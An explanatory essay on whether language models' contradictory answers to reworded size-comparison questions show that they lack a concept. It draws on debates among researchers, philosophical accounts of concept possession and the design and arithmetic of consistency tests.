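# Do contradictory answers to reworded questions show that a language model lacks the concept?

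## The argument from contradictory answers

A large language model, the kind of text-continuing program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can describe a piano or a suitcase fluently and still fail to compare their sizes consistently. It may answer "yes" when a user asks whether a piano is bigger than a suitcase, and "yes" again when the user swaps the two names. Some critics take such contradictions as proof that the model has no concept of size and only matches patterns in text. Others reply that the model has the concept but failed to use it. A concept here means what lets a thinker sort, compare and reason about things of a kind, though accounts differ on what having one requires.

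Two changes of wording produce four forms of the same question. An order swap switches the positions of the two objects, and an opposite-word swap replaces "bigger" with "smaller".

| Form | Question | If the piano is bigger | If the suitcase is bigger | If they are the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is a piano bigger than a suitcase? | yes | no | no |
| Order swap | Is a suitcase bigger than a piano? | no | yes | no |
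| Opposite-word swap | Is a piano smaller than a suitcase? | no | yes | no |
| Both swaps | Is a suitcase smaller than a piano? | yes | no | no |

Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen patterns of answers, and only the three in the table are free of contradiction. The usual example of a contradiction is "yes" to both the original and the order swap, since two things cannot each be bigger than the other. "Yes" to the original and "no" to the form with both swaps is equally contradictory, because the two questions are equivalent. Two "no" answers to the original and the order swap don't contradict each other, because both would be correct for objects of equal size, but one of them is false for a piano and a suitcase. A model that always takes the suitcase to be bigger can answer all four questions without contradicting itself.

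### How a model produces an answer

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has about 51,000 possible tokens, according to *GPT 3*, a page of experiments that the independent writer Gwern began that year. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The temperature setting controls how it picks. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Above zero, it draws at random, and higher settings make less likely tokens come up more often.

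Whether a model contradicts itself can depend on how the software picks answers from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on the original question and 0.4 on the order swap. At temperature zero it answers "yes" and then "no", which is right. If the software instead samples in proportion to the probabilities, the model answers "yes" to both questions in 32% of pairs (0.8 × 0.4). If the second probability were 0.55 instead of 0.4, the model would contradict itself every time at temperature zero, even though it would still give "yes" a higher probability on the question where "yes" is true.

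The two questions may also arrive in separate conversations. A model adapts to what came earlier in the same conversation, but *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) notes that it retains nothing long term without retraining. Unless the surrounding software carries information over, the model has no record of the first conversation when it answers the second question, so it cannot notice that its answers conflict.

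### The argument in steps

The case for a missing concept runs as follows.

1. Whoever has the concept of size gives answers to the four forms that can all be true together.
2. The model gives answers that cannot all be true together.
3. So the model lacks the concept of size.

The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about its premises or how people read them. Premise 1 seems too strong, since someone who has the concept of size might still slip when tired or confused by the phrasing. Adding a condition fixes this, because it is hard to deny that someone who has the concept *and uses it on each question* will answer consistently. With that condition, contradictory answers show only that the model either lacks the concept or did not use it on at least one of the questions.

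The argument can also fail in inferring from a model's outputs which concepts it has. The evidence is a few words of output, which depend on sampling, phrasing, and any habits from training, such as a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. Linguists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion under given demands. Anyone who concludes that the model lacks the concept needs a reason to think that its performance reflects its competence.

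### Marcus and Summers-Stay on GPT-2

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early and influential version of the argument in 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Marcus typed the openings of passages for it to continue. It gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it concluded that A is bigger than B, which repeats a premise instead of comparing A with C. Another prompt placed Delphi in Greece and left GPT-2 to fill in the language a man from there would likely speak. In three runs, it gave Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic.

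Marcus's explanation was that GPT-2 worked "without a clear sense of what concepts mean". This is looser than the numbered argument because it treats missing concepts as the best explanation of many scattered errors, and someone may find a better one. Random sampling, for example, better explains the Delphi runs. All three used the same words, so rewording did not cause the variation. The software drew each answer from a range of probabilities, and three draws are too few to tell how probable Greek was.

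In *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, Douglas Summers-Stay also examined GPT-2 and reached a more mixed conclusion. He prompted it for the meaning of "decapitated" in a sentence about Indiana Jones ducking into a cave. Most continuations involved cutting off or killing, but few mentioned a head, so he judged the concept approximately but not completely right. He also reported other researchers' work with sets of nearly identical sentences. For example, people need their air conditioner on a hot day and do not need it on a lovely day. A model that applied the concept consistently would give both of those statements a higher probability than the versions with "hot" and "lovely" swapped. GPT-2 did worse than chance on such problems.

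He concluded that GPT-2 connects the right ideas but does little to distinguish "is" from "is not". It links polar bears to the Arctic through "found in", and is more likely to produce the positive form largely because people write it more often. He also found no mechanism that would keep its statements consistent with one another. Some prompts about the current American president led mostly to Barack Obama and others to Donald Trump, because the training text spanned several years.

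A commenter replied that a person who can define a word and use it in a sentence can usually reason with it too, but that GPT-2 can have some of these abilities without the others. The commenter gave the example of a generated sentence that took a position both in favour of recycling and against it, and asked whether GPT-2 then comprehended "recycling" but not "in favour of" and "against". Summers-Stay answered that it was something like that.

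A system can be vague about whether recycling helps the environment and still have a serviceable idea of recycling. This defense is weaker for size, because "bigger than" means little apart from its direction. If a model connects pianos, suitcases and bigness but does not distinguish which object is bigger, it may well have concepts of the objects, but the critic is right that it lacks the concept of the comparison.

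### The library and the prompt

In *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, skybrian (2020) offers a way to think about contradictory answers without supposing that the model's concepts are defective. On this view, GPT-3 believes either nothing or everything, as a library does. Nobody faults a library for holding two books that contradict each other, because it only stores them. Which "book" GPT-3 continues may depend on style, so a prompt written like a flat-earth rant would get more flat-earth claims. Commenters replied that people also hold contradictory beliefs, and rationalise furiously when someone points this out. In response, skybrian granted that people miss a lot, but noted that people also ask "did I hear you correctly?" and that jokes would not work on anyone who never noticed an absurdity.

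The comparison fits the example of the two presidents very well but fits the piano and the suitcase badly, since there is unlikely to be much writing that says suitcases are bigger than pianos. Where the sources agree and the answers still contradict each other, the contradiction must have another cause.

Gwern blamed the testing. He argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, because a bad prompt or setting can make a capable model fail. What matters is whether *any* prompt works. He compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a hostile child, who could easily fail on purpose but would struggle to do very well by accident. He cited a benchmark about word meanings on which GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's own paper but above 70% with better prompts.

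Tests by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis support his point about the settings. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) reports 157 trials, most of them run at both temperature zero and a more random setting. One prompt described a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 had the child born in Barcelona at temperature zero and in Tokyo at the random setting, though only the way the software picked the words had changed. Temperature zero does not solve the problem, however. A comment under *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that if the most likely continuation is wrong, the model will repeat it every time, even where drawing many samples and ranking them would nearly always find the right answer.

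The 157 trials produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis call these totals essentially meaningless because they wrote the prompts to be hard and excluded those that a game built on GPT-3 handled well.

Gwern's slogan is weak for yes-or-no questions, where one right answer doesn't prove knowledge. A coin flip would answer "Is a piano bigger than a suitcase?" correctly half the time, and a tester who keeps changing the prompt until "yes" appears hasn't shown that the model knows the answer. Showing that it does requires a higher success rate than guessing would produce, on prompts that don't give the answer away. Testers can also find evidence that knowledge is absent. When Gwern tested whether GPT-3 could learn parity (odd against even) from examples, he looked at the probabilities behind the output and found the two possible answers at almost exactly 50:50,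 however many examples he added. He read this as no trace of learning. The slogan holds for a handful of sampled answers, but much less for the probability distribution that produced them.

### Davis and Saraswat on the trophy and the suitcase

A sharp exchange soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 concerned what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too small." The puzzle is a Winograd schema, a type of problem that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the schemas as twin sentences in which working out the pronoun seems to require common sense. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy, so the puzzle itself contains an opposite-word swap.

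ChatGPT answered wrongly, and Saraswat and Davis disagreed about whether the error meant anything. Davis called it pretty good, though not decisive, evidence that ChatGPT's grasp of how relative size affects whether something fits inside a container was not robust or reliable. He said that he got the wrong answer on his first attempt, not after trying many phrasings, and that the example probably occurred several times in the training text. He added that he would be very interested in an explanation, ideally with evidence, of why ChatGPT answered wrongly "despite having a perfectly solid grasp of all the concepts involved".

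Vijay Saraswat, also a computer scientist, replied that other prompts led ChatGPT to the other conclusion. In a simpler version that put "large" before "small", it got both right. Davis was unimpressed because the explanation that came with the right answer was nonsense. ChatGPT had reasoned that, because the sentence did not mention the suitcase's size, the suitcase was too small. He added that the challenge is to answer a straightforward question without coaxing from docile humans.

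Saraswat wrote that he had no evidence that ChatGPT carries any unified view of the world from one interaction to the next. He held that it responds to cues in the text it is given, so he would not credit it with getting things right either. Paul Bello thought "getting it right" made sense only for an agent with a reliable skill and an awareness of what it was trying to do. Léon Bottou asked why anyone should expect right answers from a system that has learned to play whatever role a conversation suggests, including that of a bad student. Davis replied to Bello that if a desk calculator adds 12 and 23 and displays 47, it got the answer wrong, and nobody needs a theory of intention to say so.

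Davis is surely right that the answer was wrong. His claim about robustness is more careful than the numbered argument, because an unreliable grasp of a concept is still some grasp of it. One transcript cannot settle his challenge, since the defender has to name a cause of failure other than a missing concept and then show that it caused the failure. The reversed order could be such a cause, but Saraswat's few examples cannot establish that it is, and on his own view the model has little standing knowledge for it to interfere with.

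A transcript from April 2023 shows how hard it can be to interpret a model's answers. Salon's *ChatGPT and its ilk are still "fake" intelligence* (2023) put the same puzzle to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and both chose the trophy. Bard added that the sentence meant the trophy was too *big* to fit, which is a sensible belief about trophies and suitcases but the opposite of what the sentence says. Bard may have understood how size relates to fitting and misread one word, or it may have produced "too big to fit" just because the phrase is common.

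### What later models fixed

Later models passed many of the prompts that earlier ones had failed. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, ran Marcus's prompts through a newer version of GPT-3. It counted three trophies and four cookies, and it gave Greek as the language of a person from Mykonos and German as that of a person from Hamburg, where GPT-2 had given Creole and English. By Alexander's count, it passed between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and 4.5 of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar example of his own each time, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones. The failure on the chain about A, B and C did not last either. Users who asked GPT-3 in 2020 whether A or C was bigger got the answer A.

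One of his remaining failures depended on wording. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but when Alexander rewrote the prompt as a statement about a person's most likely first language, it answered "English". He thought the first reply was reasonable, since Americans seldom tell one another that they speak English. If he was right, the two prompts called for different information, and the differing answers are not evidence that GPT-3 lacks a concept.

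Marcus conceded that the chance of a right answer had gone up, but in the reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had been fixed. Alexander answered that people may have such models only approximately, and only when they perform well. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and he doubted that anyone would say she lacked a faculty. One child is a small sample, but the objection still counts against premise 1.

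Alexander's actual bet was with a commenter, Vitor, for $100, that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five intricate scenes right, with ten tries at each. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five right, with Gwern as judge. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but disputed what Alexander concluded from it. He argued that developers can train on prompts that have been public for years, and reported that GPT-4o failed all four attempts at a new prompt of his, with a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. He added that you can rarely infer much from a single output, because many different mechanisms could have produced it. He is right, and this applies to failures as much as to successes. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, had already said that even a model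 that made none of the old mistakes would not show that human language works the way a GPT does.

In 2020, Davis tested models with questions about cranberry juice and sacks of flour, and he later moved to harder material. *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists his tests of GPT-4 on maths and science problems in August 2023 and of o1-preview on more such problems in October 2024.

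## What having a concept requires

The first premise of the numbered argument was that anyone who has the concept of size answers the four forms consistently. Philosophers disagree about what having a concept requires, and the premise is much more plausible on some accounts than on others. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original question about the piano and the suitcase, and also to the order swap. This is strong evidence that the model lacks the concept "bigger" on one account, but almost no evidence on another.

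### Accepting the right inferences

On an inferential account, having a concept means accepting certain inferences that involve it. Christopher Peacocke developed a detailed version in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), and Ludwig (1994) explains it in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* using the concept "and". A thinker has this concept if they find three inferences compelling: from "p and q" to p, from "p and q" to q, and from p and q taken separately to "p and q". They must find these inferences compelling because of their form, not because they derived them from a further principle.

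If having the concept "bigger" requires accepting some inference, the obvious candidate is the one from "X is bigger than Y" to "Y is not bigger than X". A model that answers "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" seems to reject it. Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), points out that nobody can be required to accept every instance of an inference. Someone may understand "if p then q; p; therefore q" and still not recognise a case in which one premise is 500,000 words long. But "Is a piano bigger than a suitcase?" is seven words long, so length doesn't explain the model's contradictory answers.

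The evidence is still indirect, because a model that gets the two questions in separate conversations never has to accept or reject the inference. A tester could give it the premise that X is bigger than Y and ask whether Y can also be bigger than X. If it answers no, it accepts the inference, and its contradictory answers about pianos must have some other cause.

Fodor's main objection is that nobody can say which inferences belong to a concept. If they all do, no two people share any concept, because practically everyone has some eccentric beliefs about practically everything. If only some do, there has to be a principled way to separate truths of meaning from ordinary truths, and he thinks no one has found one. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) raises the same doubt against Peacocke. The problem is serious for "tree", because it is unclear whether being taller than an inch when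 adult is part of the concept. It seems much milder for "bigger". "Two things can't each be bigger than the other" is as good a candidate for a truth of meaning as any, while "pianos are bigger than suitcases" is plainly an ordinary truth about pianos.

Peacocke's condition for having the concept "red" is partly about the beliefs a thinker forms from perception. If "bigger" has a similar condition, a model trained only on text fails it even if its answers are consistent, and a critic doesn't need contradictory answers to show that the model lacks the concept.

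### Being able to recombine

Gareth Evans's generality constraint requires that a thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. Fodor describes the equivalent for relations, where a mind that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

A thinker who can think that a piano is bigger than a suitcase must also be able to think that a suitcase is bigger than a piano. This constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, not which ones they accept, so saying "yes" to both does not violate it.

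Answering "yes" twice is a problem if the model does so because it can't tell the two thoughts apart. It then has only a loose association between pianos, suitcases and size, much as Summers-Stay suspected of GPT-2. The probabilities of the answers can help show whether this is so, because a model can say "yes" both times and still give "yes" a higher probability in one order than in the other. If "yes" is more probable in the correct order over many pairs, the model distinguishes the two thoughts. Equal probabilities over many pairs would suggest that it doesn't, unless they are all close to 1, where a strong bias toward "yes" could hide any difference.

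Peacocke draws a related principle from his own account. According to Ludwig, the principle is that someone who has the concept F and then acquires a concept of a new object can think that the new object is F. A model that has just read that a "dax" is a box two metres wide should therefore be able to compare the size of a dax with that of a suitcase. If it can compare only famous objects, that is evidence against its having the concept, even if it never contradicts itself.

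### Having an internal item that stands for size

Cognitive scientists mostly treat concepts as mental representations, items inside a thinker that stand for things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as the standard view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) illustrates it with Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and so comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, each belief is an internal symbol made of smaller symbols, and Sue's concept of "taller" is the smaller symbol that stands for it.

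On Fodor's version, someone has the concept "dog" if they can think about dogs as dogs, and not just as, say, Granny's favourite animals. They don't need to know anything else about dogs or be able to do anything else with them. Stainton and Viger (2000) quote his earlier claim that having one concept never requires having any other. If so, a thinker could have "bigger" without "smaller", and failing the opposite-word swap would be no evidence that a model lacks "bigger". Failing the order swap would be no evidence either, because a model that falsely believes a suitcase is bigger than a piano must have the concept "bigger" to hold that belief.

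McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, thinks even this requirement is too strong. Just as people with paralysed legs still have legs, someone with a splitting headache or a brain injury may have a concept but be unable to think or reason with it. If he is right, no wrong answer could show that a concept is missing. Right answers would also be much weaker evidence that a model has the concept, so someone would have to look for it inside the model. Even that might not settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Daniel Dennett argued that it can make sense to say a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents that thought.

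The item also has to stand for size rather than something else. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that text alone cannot settle what it stands for. The paper describes two communities in different worlds that share no concepts, but whose languages happen to have the same words and the same probabilities linking one word to another. A model trained on the text could not determine which world's concepts the words refer to. The argument requires only that this case be possible, however improbable, so it gives little reason to doubt what "bigger" stands for in an actual model.

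"Heavier than" follows the same logic as "bigger than". If A is heavier than B, then B can't be heavier than A, and if B is also heavier than C, then A is heavier than C. A model that had learned only about weight could answer all four questions about the piano and the suitcase correctly. To tell the two concepts apart, a tester needs pairs like a beach ball and a bowling ball, where the bigger object is the lighter one.

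### A skill that comes in degrees

The remaining account takes concepts to be abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of this view, the concept "cat" might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. This account overlaps with the inferential one, and an older version of the encyclopedia's entry lists Robert Brandom, who explains concepts through inference, among the ability theorists.

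Abilities come in degrees, so a model that contradicts itself on 5% of pairs has more of the concept than one that does so on 60%. The account sets no threshold for having the concept. Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, argues that having a concept does not require fully understanding it, which would allow for some contradictions, with no specified limit. Internal representations may also be graded. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) finds representations in language models that combine definition-like structure with the fuzzy boundaries of human categories.

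Fodor's attack on this account helps decide which contradictions matter. No one can sort every dog from everything else, since some dogs died long ago and others might look exactly like cats. If the concept required that, no one would have it. An ability theorist can require success only with good examples in favourable conditions. Fodor thinks this restriction ruins the account, because good examples don't combine. Daylight is best for recognising blue things and night is best for recognising night-flying birds, so being able to recognise each in its best conditions doesn't enable you to recognise a blue night-flying bird. Whether or not he is right, the restriction makes sense for comparisons. Saying "yes" both ways round when comparing the sizes of a piano and a suitcase matters much more than doing so for a football and a toaster, which are close in size.

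A critic who argues from contradictory answers that a model lacks a concept therefore needs an inferential or ability account of what having a concept requires. A defender can side with Fodor and reject both accounts, but then cannot use the model's many correct answers as proof that it has the concept.

### Competence and performance

Even on the inferential account, someone who has a concept can make mistakes in using it. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics in 1965 to deal with such cases. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has misspoken. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the relevant knowledge.

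Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, redefine performance and competence so that applying the distinction to a language model doesn't assume that the model knows things as people do. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily suspect a model of passing a test without the competence, as a cheating student does, but seldom consider that it might have the competence and still fail, as an anxious student does.

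Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways a model can fail a test of an ability it has. One is that the test also requires some other ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", was better English. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. This comparison often gave better results, because the models did not have to state a judgement about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can follow another person's false belief. A model that can't reply in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

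A model may also answer wrongly because it has too little computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing many times before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf show it filling the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big, which is the same kind of problem as the trophy and the suitcase. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". One sentence with two possible answers is weak evidence, although Geiping and colleagues also found that scores on reasoning benchmarks improved with more repetitions. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so whatever it had learned about size and fit was already there when it answered wrongly. This counts against the objection that the extra processing created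 the competence instead of revealing it.

Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. The network learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still made it get new problems wrong until later training removed them. Such interference is one possible cause of Bard's wrong answer about the trophy.

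Critics may also judge models by a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this anthropofabulation, the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. One example is expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring people's mistakes. People also contradict themselves when a question is reworded, so a single contradiction cannot show that a model lacks a concept unless it would show the same about a person.

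### When the appeal to performance is an empty excuse

Anyone who attributes a model's wrong answers to performance errors needs to identify what interfered and predict when the errors will go away. Otherwise, they could dismiss every wrong answer as a slip while counting every right answer as evidence of competence, and no result could count against the model.

Developmental psychologists have long had to meet this demand, and Firestone describes one case where the appeal to performance limits succeeded and one where it failed. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. If so, they should do better on a test that doesn't involve their hands, and they do. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak,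 perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not an adequate explanation, and the case for a real difference between chimpanzees and humans became stronger.

Firestone finds a similar failure in nine image-recognition networks. They could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but they were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The usual explanations do not account for this, because the researchers had ruled out blurred vision and people had to choose between the same two labels as the networks.

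Disputes about language models can work the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program that runs code. Their reply is a proper appeal to performance because it predicts that models with such a tool will solve the puzzles.

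Different excuses for the contradictory answers about the piano and the suitcase lead to different predictions. If the cause is a habit of saying "yes", the contradictions should mostly disappear when the model has to name the bigger object. If the cause is random sampling, they should disappear at temperature zero. A defender who proposes yet another factor after each prediction fails has only that excuse to support the claim that the model has the concept.

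Some causes of contradictory answers don't excuse the model. Millière and Rathkopf require that an auxiliary demand be conceptually independent of the ability under test. A bias towards answering "yes" qualifies, because producing that word has nothing to do with size. Keeping track of which object comes first doesn't qualify, because direction is part of the comparison. If a model contradicts itself because it loses track of that order, the critic has found a failure in its grasp of the comparison. The failure may be wider than the critic supposed, since the same model would probably also mix up who loves whom.

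### Concept, fact and belief

A contradiction might also come from lacking a fact rather than the concept. Someone who has never heard of a quoll or a numbat can't say which is bigger, although they know what "bigger" means. If they are asked whether a quoll is bigger than a numbat, and then the reverse, and guess independently with an even chance of "yes", they will say "yes" to both questions a quarter of the time. The table separates this case from a missing concept and from a missing stable belief.

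| What the model lacks | Likely answers | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The concept "bigger" | Contradictions about all sorts of objects, including ones whose sizes the question states | Neither more facts nor a clearer wording |
| The fact about these objects | Guesses that may conflict, or one wrong answer repeated consistently in every form | Stating the two sizes |
| A stable belief about them | The right answer in some wordings and the wrong one in others | Putting both questions in one conversation, so that the model can settle on an answer |

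Asking both questions together would also keep the person who has never heard of a quoll from saying "yes" twice, even though they still wouldn't know which animal is bigger. Stating the sizes is therefore the better way to tell a missing fact from an unstable belief, though it also requires the separate skill of comparing numbers.

A person may answer a question differently on two days because their belief changed in between. If a model starts each conversation in the same state and gives different answers in two fresh conversations, the difference must come from the wording or the sampling. A change of mind is therefore a poor explanation, which raises the question of whether the model had a belief at all.

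### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out what would have to be true inside a model for it to have beliefs. They reject the argument that a model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people track the truth at least some of the time because doing so is useful. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

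They look for an internal marking of sentences as true or false that the model uses to produce its output. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy.** The marking should be mostly right about things that the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and probability, and it should not change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
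- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as numbers and the locations of cities.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it to produce its answers.

Coherence is the standard most relevant to contradictions. One of their examples is a model with very different beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". We could not say what such a model really believes. The second sentence is slightly weaker, since it would also be true if the numbers were equal, so coherence strictly requires only that the model be at least as confident of the second as of the first.

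Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model's internal representations, which don't always contradict each other when its answers do. A model could internally mark "a piano is bigger than a suitcase" as true and the reverse as false, yet answer "yes" when asked about either because it tends to answer "yes". It would do well on coherence but badly on use. To test use, they suggest changing the marking and seeing whether the model's answers change. For example, if a user who wants to save money is choosing between a $50 record player and a $75 one, a model that relies on its belief that 75 is bigger than 50 recommends the $50 one. If researchers push that belief towards "false" and the model starts recommending the $75 one as cheaper, it was using the belief.

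A contradiction can also come from the method of measurement. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activations, to tell whether the model took a sentence to be true. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had picked up something other than belief that coincided with truth in the original sentences, not that the models had contradictory beliefs. Likewise, a model may give contradictory answers to reworded questions because the questions measure something other than whether it has the concept.

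Coherence alone isn't enough for belief either. A model that never contradicts itself might be tracking what most Westerners believe rather than what is true, since the two can be equally coherent. The standards are for beliefs, and having a belief requires more than having a concept. A model that believes a piano is bigger than a suitcase must have the concept "bigger", but a model with no settled belief about their sizes might have it too.

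## How a consistency test works and what its score means

A consistency test applies the rewordings used for the piano and the suitcase to many pairs of objects and counts how often a model's answers conflict. The usual score is the contradiction rate, the share of question pairs whose two answers cannot both be true. The rate depends partly on how readily the model says "yes", on the prompt, and on how the tester chose the pairs, so a high rate alone does not show that the model has a poor grasp of size.

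### Building the test

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) built a large test from paired questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Such a test has six steps.

1. Choose objects with well-documented sizes and leave out obscure ones, so that missing facts cause few of the errors. The gap in size matters too. Arcuschin and colleagues paired items with close values, which makes a demanding test of facts. A test for the concept of size needs wide gaps, like the one between a piano and a suitcase.
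2. Write forms of each question whose right answers depend on one another. An order swap always gives one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so neither answer is right more often overall.
3. Remove ambiguous pairs. A ladder is longer than a refrigerator but takes up less room, so a model could say "yes" in both orders by taking "bigger" in two senses. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to filter out such cases.
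4. Ask each question in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.
5. Ask each question several times, to estimate how probable each answer is.
6. Compare the answers, and set aside replies that are neither "yes" nor "no".

Asking each question repeatedly matters because a few answers can mislead. If a model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" to a question, there is an 11% chance that at least eight of ten replies will agree. In a test with thousands of pairs, some will look like firm contradictions by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues drew ten answers per question, then drew 100 for the eight models with the fewest contradictions. On average, 76% of the pairs they had flagged still qualified as contradictions.

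A low consistency score can be misleading. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) had models label how two sentences were related, then changed the tag "Sentence1:" to "[Sentence1]". On one dataset, the new labels from a model called T5-base matched its old ones 0% of the time. Random guessing between two labels would have matched about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the new format disrupted the model's labelling, not that the model was ignorant.

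An order swap asks a model whether A is larger than B, then whether B is larger than A. Two "no" answers count as a contradiction only if the tester has ruled out ties, and it is fairer to tell the model that the two objects differ in size.

Using all four forms helps identify the habit behind a contradiction. The table shows how a model would answer about the piano and the suitcase under each of four rules.

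| Rule | Original | Order swap | Opposite-word swap | Both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the true sizes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Always say "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Treat the first-named object as bigger | yes | yes | no | no |
| Read "smaller" as "bigger" | yes | no | yes | no |

The order swap alone can't distinguish a habit of saying "yes" from a habit of favouring the first-named object, but the questions with "smaller" can. A model that always says "yes" also looks perfectly consistent if a tester compares only the original question with the form that has both swaps, because both have the same right answer. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that a small model called Electra scored 100% for consistency when they reversed the sentences in each pair in one dataset, because it labelled every pair "equivalent".

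### The contradiction rate

Suppose a model says "yes" to true questions with probability p and to false ones with probability q. An order-swapped pair contains one question of each kind. If the two answers are independent, the model says "yes" to both with probability pq and "no" to both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so

contradiction rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| Model | p | q | Contradiction rate | Accuracy |
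|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| Leans neither way | 0.80 | 0.20 | 32% | 80% |
| Leans towards "yes" | 0.965 | 0.55 | about 55% | 71% |

The model that leans towards "yes" contradicts itself more often than one that guesses, even though it says "yes" to almost every true question and only about half of the false ones. This can happen because the formula is equivalent to ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½), which is above 50% whenever p and q are both above one half or both below it. In those cases the model has an answer bias, meaning that it favours the same answer whether the question is true or false. A rate above 50% is therefore a sign of answer bias. It doesn't show that the model is worse than chance at telling which object is bigger.

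A model that leans towards "no" instead, saying "yes" to 45% of true questions and 3.5% of false ones, also has a contradiction rate of about 55%. Nearly all of its contradictions are double "no" answers, so a tester who counted only double "yes" answers would record a rate below 2%. This undercount is a real risk because Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no" whether or not "no" means agreement, whereas people tend to agree.

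These rates are for sampled answers. At temperature zero, if p and q were the same for every pair, the rate would be 0% for the model that leans neither way and 100% for the one that leans towards "yes".

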